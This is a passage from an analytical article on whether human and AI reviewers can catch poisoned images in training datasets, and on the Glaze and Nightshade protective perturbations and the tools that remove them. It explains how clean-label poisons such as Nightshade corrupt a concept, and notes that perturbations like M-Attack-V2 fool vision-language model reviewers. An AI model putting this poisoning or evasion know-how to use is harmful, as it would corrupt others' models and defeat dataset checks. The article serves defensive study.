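Targets can also be far rarer than 2%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Fifty poisoned images among 3,500 clean ones make up 1.4% of the total. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is well below the game's 0.15% cutoff.

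Reviewers might instead make the opposite error and flag too many pictures. In laboratory searches, people often learn after each answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the shift towards "absent" larger. Dataset reviewers normally get no such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they widened a category as its members became rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a suspicious picture might therefore start to flag pictures they would have accepted earlier in the day. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with perturbed images.

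### Long shifts

Organisers of annotation projects expect annotators to tire. *ImagenWorld* allowed its annotators at most 200 samples a week, and *MEMO-Bench* required breaks of at least 15 minutes. The evidence that annotators tire is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, a trend that was clear for two of the three people and weak for the third. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common.

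Hata and colleagues looked for the same decline in image work and didn't find it. Among workers who completed at least 100 verification tasks, the share of votes that matched the majority was 88.1% at the start and 89.0% at the end. For image descriptions, accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6%, even though the busiest 1% of workers put in the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. This is much more data than three people can provide, and the work was visual. But the workers could stop at any time, so the tired ones may have stopped working. Accuracy was also judged by agreement with other workers, so if everybody overlooked the same faint noise, nobody would be counted as wrong.

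In a search for poisoned images, a run of identical answers doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. With 50 poisons in 3,550 images, a perfect reviewer would answer "clean" about 70 times for every "perturbed", and a reviewer who answered "clean" every time without looking would be right 98.6% of the time. To tell them apart, the people running the review have to plant images whose correct answer is known.

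Planted images may also help reviewers find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found a larger share of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known T and circled it after the answer. Airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so a developer who planted images with home-made noise of 8/255 might do little to help reviewers find a smooth blotch or a slight warp. Many other remedies for missing rare targets have failed, including forced delays and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet.

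### Fifty poisons among 3,500 clean images

Suppose a reviewer looks through the 3,550 images and performs like the people who judged M-Attack-V2 at 8/255, with a hit rate of 27.4% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. The reviewer flags about 14 poisons and 242 clean images, so one flag in 19 is correct. If the developer deletes every flagged image, the dataset loses 7% of its clean images and keeps 36 poisons, and the poison rate falls from 1.4% to 1.1%.

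Those rates come from a test in which half of the pictures were altered. With so few poisons, the reviewer would probably flag pictures less readily. The second row below therefore keeps d-prime at 0.88 but lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%. The last two rows add a second reviewer with the original rates, who makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Review | Poisons flagged, of 50 | Clean images flagged, of 3,500 | Share of flags that are poisons |
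|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 242 | 5% |
| The same reviewer, more cautious | 4 | 35 | 10% |
| Two reviewers, at least one flags | 24 | 466 | 5% |
| Two reviewers, both flag | 4 | 17 | 18% |

Reviewers don't come close to cleaning the dataset in any row of the table. Assuming that they miss things independently is also optimistic, because if one person misses noise in gravel, the next person probably will too.

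The images flagged in the first look can serve as a shortlist, even though a single pass can't be expected to clean the dataset. Looking at the 256 flagged images again, enlarged and for 30 seconds each, takes about two hours. If the reviewer confirms even one poison, the developer learns that there has been an attack and what the noise looks like. A spot check could also reveal an attack. A random sample of 200 images contains about three poisons on average, and the reviewer has about a 54% chance of flagging at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise it among about 14 flagged clean images.

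### If the reviewers have the originals

People do better when they can see the original beside each picture. At the rates from Laidlaw and colleagues' same-or-different test at 8/255, the reviewer would flag about 20 poisons (39%) and 144 clean images (4.1%). At the rates from Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test with students, the reviewer would flag 38 poisons (75.9%) and 182 clean images (5.2%), though that test included some very visible attacks.

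However, reviewers who have the original files can use a program to make the comparison, and it will find all 50 poisons without a false alarm if nobody has resized or recompressed the pictures. The program needs only a cryptographic hash of each original, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes completely if a single pixel value changes. LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, computed such hashes for its images in early 2023, after other researchers had shown how someone could poison the collection. Anyone who downloads the pictures now can discard those that no longer match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, but it also removes pictures that a website has harmlessly recompressed.

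The hashes don't help if a picture was already poisoned when LAION first recorded it, but the dataset might also contain the original. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12% of the dataset. If an attacker perturbs a popular photograph, many clean copies may remain. Software could compare near-identical copies and look for differences that resizing and compression don't explain, but this is harder than comparing hashes, and an attacker can avoid it by using unpublished photographs.

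### What two large audits found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels. They used a model to predict the label of each example. Where no pretrained model was available, they trained one and used its predictions for examples it had not trained on. They ranked the examples by how far the model's probability for the given label fell below its probability for the most likely alternative, and sent those with the largest gaps to Mechanical Turk. Five workers judged each example while viewing typical examples of both labels. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

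The model flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and the workers found that 2,916 of those were mislabeled, or 5.8% of the set. In CIFAR-10's test set, they found 54 wrong labels among 10,000 images. The average error rate across all ten sets was at least 3.3%. These datasets are among the most closely studied in the field, and anyone who compared the pictures with their labels could have seen the errors. Years of use by many people are therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

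The same procedure can miss clean-label poisons even when the model flags them. Suppose the model misclassifies a poisoned frog as "airplane". Five workers then look at the image, see a frog and confirm the label, which clears the poison. In ImageNet, workers cleared 2,524 of the flagged images in this way. Most of these must have been ordinary mistakes by the model, but a developer who worries about poisoning should keep the list. At the same rate, a set of 3,500 images would yield about 177 harmless disagreements. If the model also misclassified all 50 poisons, more than one in five images on the list would be a poison, a better ratio than any in the table above. That is a large assumption, since the poisons may not fool the checking model at all.

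The second audit looked for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, Thiel (2023) found many hundreds of known images. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that more than 32 million entries were examined. Viewing each one for a second would take a person more than four working years. The audit mainly matched image fingerprints against databases of known material, and the researchers did not view abuse content. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to those already found, and outside organisations verified the new candidates.

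LAION reports 1,008 confirmed links, or about one in 5.8 million. Someone viewing random pictures at one per second would need about 1,600 hours to find one. LAION later compared its collection with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, again without anyone looking at the pictures. It concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough.

Extremely harmful pictures passed every filter, though unlike faint noise they would have been obvious to anyone who saw them. They were found using a list of known examples, and no such list exists for a new poison. Thiel's search for similar pictures might work better against poisoning, because once a reviewer has confirmed one poison, software can look for others with similar features.

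### What AI reviewers add

Vision-language models now do part of the checking in many projects. For *LENS* (2025), a second team of annotators and the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B both checked the whole dataset, and people re-examined whatever the model marked invalid. In *AutoVDC* (2025), one model flags possible label errors, a vision-language model confirms or rejects them, and people see only the confirmed ones. This saves a lot of labour, but a poisoned image whose label both models accept never reaches a person. Neither project prompts its models to check for altered pixels.

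Screening 3,550 images with a model would cost about $6 at GPT-4o's price in *SCOOTER*, compared with about $30 for five hours of human work at Hata and colleagues' rate of pay. A model that sees each picture separately also doesn't get tired or adjust to the rarity of poisons. But *SCOOTER* didn't test how well a model spots noise of 8/255, and GPT-4o is two years old. If today's models wrongly flagged about 4% of clean pictures, as GPT-4o did, they would still raise about 140 false alarms in this dataset.

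A perturbation can also fool an AI reviewer. M-Attack-V2, for instance, often makes current models misdescribe a picture with a perturbation limit of 8/255, while a person is much harder to fool about what it shows. It therefore makes sense to have a person and a model describe the same picture and to inspect the pixels wherever they disagree, even when the person is plainly right.

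## Glaze and Nightshade: protective perturbations that artists can see

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the University of Chicago that artists use to perturb their pictures before posting them online, so that image generators learn something false from them. LightShed, a paper on removing such perturbations, reports that people had downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times by 2025. Some of those downloads must be updates or repeat installations, but far more people have probably looked at perturbed pictures through these programs than in all the experiments on visibility combined.

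A poisoner hopes strangers will overlook the change, but an artist can compare the altered image with the original, has to approve it, and then shows it to customers.

### A false style and a false concept

To copy a living artist's style, someone can download about 20 of the artist's pictures, train an existing image generator on them for less than 20 minutes, and then request new pictures in that style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a way to disrupt this. Their program first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's. An image generator redraws the artist's picture in that style, with the same objects in the same places. Glaze then perturbs the original so that its features move towards those of the redrawn version:

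$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_T)\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)-p,\ 0\big)$$

Here $F$ turns a picture into the features that the generator works with, $x$ is the original, $x_T$ is the redrawn version, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $p$ is the limit on LPIPS, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. The method is feature collision with a style as the target. The last term is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds $p$, so nothing in the objective favors changing the picture less than the limit allows.

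The Glaze Project's website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait treated with Glaze. People might see no change in it, while a model might process it as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

Art is harder to protect this way than faces are. A face recognition model mainly needs features that tell people apart, but a generator rebuilds whole pictures, so its features must also include objects, positions and colours. According to Shan and colleagues, shifting these features by the same amount takes a larger perturbation. They adapted three earlier protection tools to art and gave them the same LPIPS limit as Glaze. Artists rated the best of the three as successful in only 41% of cases.

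Nightshade attacks a concept instead of a style. It can perturb a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, while the caption remains "dog". Because the caption is still accurate, the picture is a clean-label poison. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that even a generator with billions of training pictures has relatively few for any one concept. They report that fewer than 100 poisons can corrupt a concept in the generator Stable Diffusion XL.

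### Why both programs limit LPIPS

Glaze and Nightshade both limit LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. LPIPS compares two pictures by their neural-network features, and Shan and colleagues justify using it in the Glaze paper by its popularity as a measure of perceived distortion. Its advantage here is that it allows larger pixel changes wherever the metric's network barely responds to them, whereas a pixel limit of 8/255 permits the same change in every part of a picture.

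The LPIPS limit is 0.05 in most of the Glaze experiments and 0.07 for Nightshade. Both are fairly strict. Jian and Yang's poisoned photographs, whose perturbations stayed within 8/255, had average LPIPS scores of 0.15 to 0.24, roughly three to five times the Glaze limit. The comparison is approximate because the teams may have used different versions of LPIPS.

LPIPS is an average over the picture. If a tenth of the picture scores about 0.5 and the rest scores zero, the average is 0.05, so even a strict limit on the average allows a few conspicuous patches.

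Shan and colleagues describe Glaze's perturbations as "barely perceptible" in their abstract, "imperceptible" in their account of the artist's aims, and "unnoticeable to human eye" beside a diagram. The Nightshade paper calls its poison images "visually identical" to ordinary images. The 185 participants in its user study judged images produced by poisoned generators rather than the poison images themselves.

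### What artists would post

The Glaze team asked 1,156 artists about the perturbed pictures. Each artist saw three randomly chosen pairs of an original and its glazed version, and said whether they would be willing to post the glazed one on their personal website instead of the original. Artists also compared four imitations with four originals and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. The table combines both sets of answers.

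| LPIPS limit | Willing to post | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | not asked | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | not reported |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | shown only in a graph | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 improved the protection rating by less than three points and reduced willingness by about 60 points. On these figures, artists would have little reason to choose a stronger setting unless they expected someone to try to remove the perturbation.

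Shan and colleagues summarise the result as 92% of artists finding the perturbations small enough "not to disrupt the value of their art". But the question was whether the artists would be willing to post the images, and people may be willing to post a picture even if they can see its flaws. A third of the artists accepted a limit of 0.2, which Shan and colleagues call clearly visible. One participant wrote that they were willing to sacrifice some image quality for protection. More than 80% said they already used cruder methods online, such as watermarks or reduced resolution.

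The respondents were probably more tolerant of perturbations than artists in general. Professional artists who were worried about AI helped distribute the survey, and over half of all respondents were interested in actions such as joining a lawsuit against AI companies. Participants also judged randomly chosen pictures, and they might be less tolerant of changes to their own. However, the survey included no pairs of identical pictures, so some of the 6% who refused even at 0.03 may have objected to something other than the perturbation.

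The average also combines different kinds of art. If a fifth of the pictures were flat-coloured cartoons, and respondents refused 40% of the time for those but never for the other pictures, overall willingness would still be 92%. A cartoonist would need the figure for cartoons, which the paper doesn't give.

### Flat colour and smooth backgrounds

The first limitation the developers list on the Glaze Project's page is that changes are "more visible on art with flat colors and smooth backgrounds". Masking predicts this, and line art on white paper has the same weakness.

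The release notes show how long the developers have worked on this. Thacker (2023), of the graphics news site CG Channel, described the changes in version 1.0, and Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) reproduces later notes.

| Version | Date | What the developers announced about visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2023 | Changes moved to areas where they have less visual impact; better results on large areas of flat colour |
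| 1.1.1 | February 2024 | Fix for a bug in 1.1 that caused "significantly more artifacts" |
| 2.0 | April 2024 | Less noticeable changes; a remedy for patches left where the computation had not settled |

Softpedia lists the April notes under version 1.1.1, but one line in them matches the official announcement of Glaze 2.0. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* also describes the new version as less visible to the human eye.

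Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in an outside test, reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They ran Glaze 1.1.1 and 2.0 on cartoon-style pictures by the artist Stas Voloshin, with 2.0 at its highest setting, and judged that 2.0 made more visible changes, spread evenly over the pictures. The comparison covered only one artist's work, and the researchers judged it by eye. Both accounts could be right if 2.0 is less visible at ordinary settings. Glaze's developers also promised much stronger protection for smooth art such as anime in the April notes, and at the highest setting that extra strength may well have required larger changes to those pictures.

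No one knows how many artists are unhappy with the look of their glazed pictures. A reader of Piltch's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*, an article on Tom's Hardware, commented that changes are much more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, but the wording is so close to the developers' own warning that the reader may have been repeating it. Other artists have said they are glad to have the tools. Zakuga, who spoke to Scientific American, takes some comfort from both programs, and the magazine reported that they leave a picture looking effectively unchanged. Neither statement shows how common complaints are. The developers' warning and repeated fixes are better evidence that the changes are visible, because the developers had no motive to invent a defect in their own program.

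### Artists are stricter than dataset reviewers

Artists can compare a glazed picture with the original, which they know better than any volunteer in an experiment knows a photograph. If they chose one even blue for a background, they know that the faint mottling in it isn't theirs. A dataset reviewer who sees only the glazed version could mistake the mottling for paper grain, the texture of a digital brush or heavy compression.

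Artists may also reject a slight roughness because it makes their work look careless, which would hardly matter to a reviewer. We therefore can't use artists' reactions to Glaze to estimate how many perturbed pictures a reviewer would catch. Their reactions show that a limit on a perceptual metric doesn't keep changes invisible in every picture, even when the developers chose that limit with help from artists. The problem is probably worse for illustrations than for photographs, because illustrations more often contain large areas of perfectly even colour.

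The pictures that reach a dataset may also look better than the program's average output, because an artist who dislikes the result can choose a weaker setting or not post the picture. But unlike a private attack, Glaze and Nightshade are available to anyone, so reviewers can download them, perturb a few pictures and learn what the traces look like.

### Whether the visible cost buys protection

Hönig and colleagues also tested how well Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools protect a style, with each tool set to maximum protection. They took 18 pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected versions. They generated pictures for ten prompts per artist and paired each with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the better picture in each pair, and in a separate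 study the one closer to the artist's style. If the protection had no effect, people should choose the imitation made from protected pictures 50% of the time.

| How the imitator used the glazed pictures | Chosen for quality | Chosen for style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on them directly | 22% | 31% |
| Cleaned them first, with the most effective of four methods | 39% | 42% |
| Used whichever of the four methods worked best for each picture | 57% | 51% |

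Even without cleaning, Glaze protected less well than its developers had reported. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implied a figure of at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in how the two teams trained the generator, which artists cannot control. Cleaning with ordinary image-processing tools removed much of the remaining protection.

Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. The last row of the table supports this only in part. In that row, human raters had picked the best of four attempts, while the imitation of unprotected art had only one, which is how the figures could rise above 50%. One cleaning method still reached only 39%. Each figure rests on 500 votes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that shortfall, and some protection apparently survived.

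Glaze's protection varied widely between artists. With the same cleaning method, raters chose the imitation for quality in 12% of cases for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. The generator also imitated that contemporary artist poorly when it trained on unprotected art, so the low figure may not be entirely due to Glaze. Artists can't check in advance how well Glaze will protect them.

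Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that might show the tools' weaknesses, so most of the raters were not artists. The researchers argue that laypeople's opinions still matter because laypeople are potential customers.

The Glaze Project replied that the most effective cleaning method uses a generative model to redraw much of a picture's fine detail, which removes part of the artist's style along with the perturbation. In the developers' tests, this often damaged faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. They confirmed that the method had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in June 2024 to resist it better.

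They also conceded that the method removes Glaze's protection more easily from smooth, flat-coloured styles, because these contain less detail for it to destroy. This is a problem for cartoonists, since Glaze is also most visible on such pictures.

Hönig and colleagues argue that the tools give artists a false sense of security and may encourage them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The developers compare Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though people get past them. Partial protection helps artists who have to post pictures to find work, if it makes their style harder to imitate or the imitations worse, but it could hurt those who would otherwise have posted nothing. The survey suggests that both kinds of artist exist, since over 95% of its participants posted their work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it or expected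 to.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that can find and remove the perturbations, a problem that making them less visible would not solve. The software can learn from examples because Glaze and Nightshade are public. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. By comparison, people caught only about a quarter of M-Attack-V2's perturbed photographs at 8/255. The pictures and attacks were different, but the gap is wide enough that a developer worried about Nightshade should use software to look for it.

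In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues tested a detector that found fewer than 53% of the glazed pictures. But they trained it on only 20 of the artist's originals and no glazed examples, so the test is weak evidence of what an opponent with a copy of Glaze could do.

Foerster and colleagues' method removes the perturbation as well as detecting it, which lets a company or an imitator train on the picture. Detection alone might suit many artists. A major concern in the 2023 survey was that companies used artists' work without permission, and a company that detects the perturbation and discards the picture isn't using it. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster says that artists need to know they are still at risk and calls for protection that puts their needs first.

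### Attempts at less visible protection

*Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the visible damage. Its method maps the areas where the eye is most sensitive and weakens the perturbation there. It also estimates how hard a picture is to protect and adjusts the strength accordingly. Ahn and colleagues report much better-looking pictures with no loss of protection. The map should help most with paintings that mix smooth and textured areas. A cartoon in flat colours has few textured areas to move the changes to.

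*My Art My Choice* (2023) lets artists balance protection against visible change. That is reasonable, since the survey showed how much artists differ in what they will accept. But to choose well, artists need to know how much protection each setting gives, and Hönig and colleagues found that this varies from artist to artist. *StyleProtect* (2025) aims its perturbations at the parts of a generator that respond most to style. In principle, this wastes less of the permitted change on other features. Shan and colleagues redrew the picture in another style first for the same reason.

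With all of these methods, a defender has only one chance to protect an image, while someone who wants to remove the protection can wait for better tools, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out. A fainter perturbation is more pleasant to look at but isn't necessarily harder to remove.

In July 2026, the Glaze Project's page still gave version 2.1, then two years old, as the latest update. It listed two known attacks on Glaze, one by Hönig and colleagues and an earlier one called IMPRESS, but not LightShed. The developers still recommend Glaze as the strongest tool against style mimicry, but warn that it is "not a permanent solution" and does little for styles that generators can already imitate well, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. They expect artists to glaze their pictures again as new versions appear.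 That helps with new uploads, but as Hönig and colleagues note, the older version of a picture may survive in a web archive.
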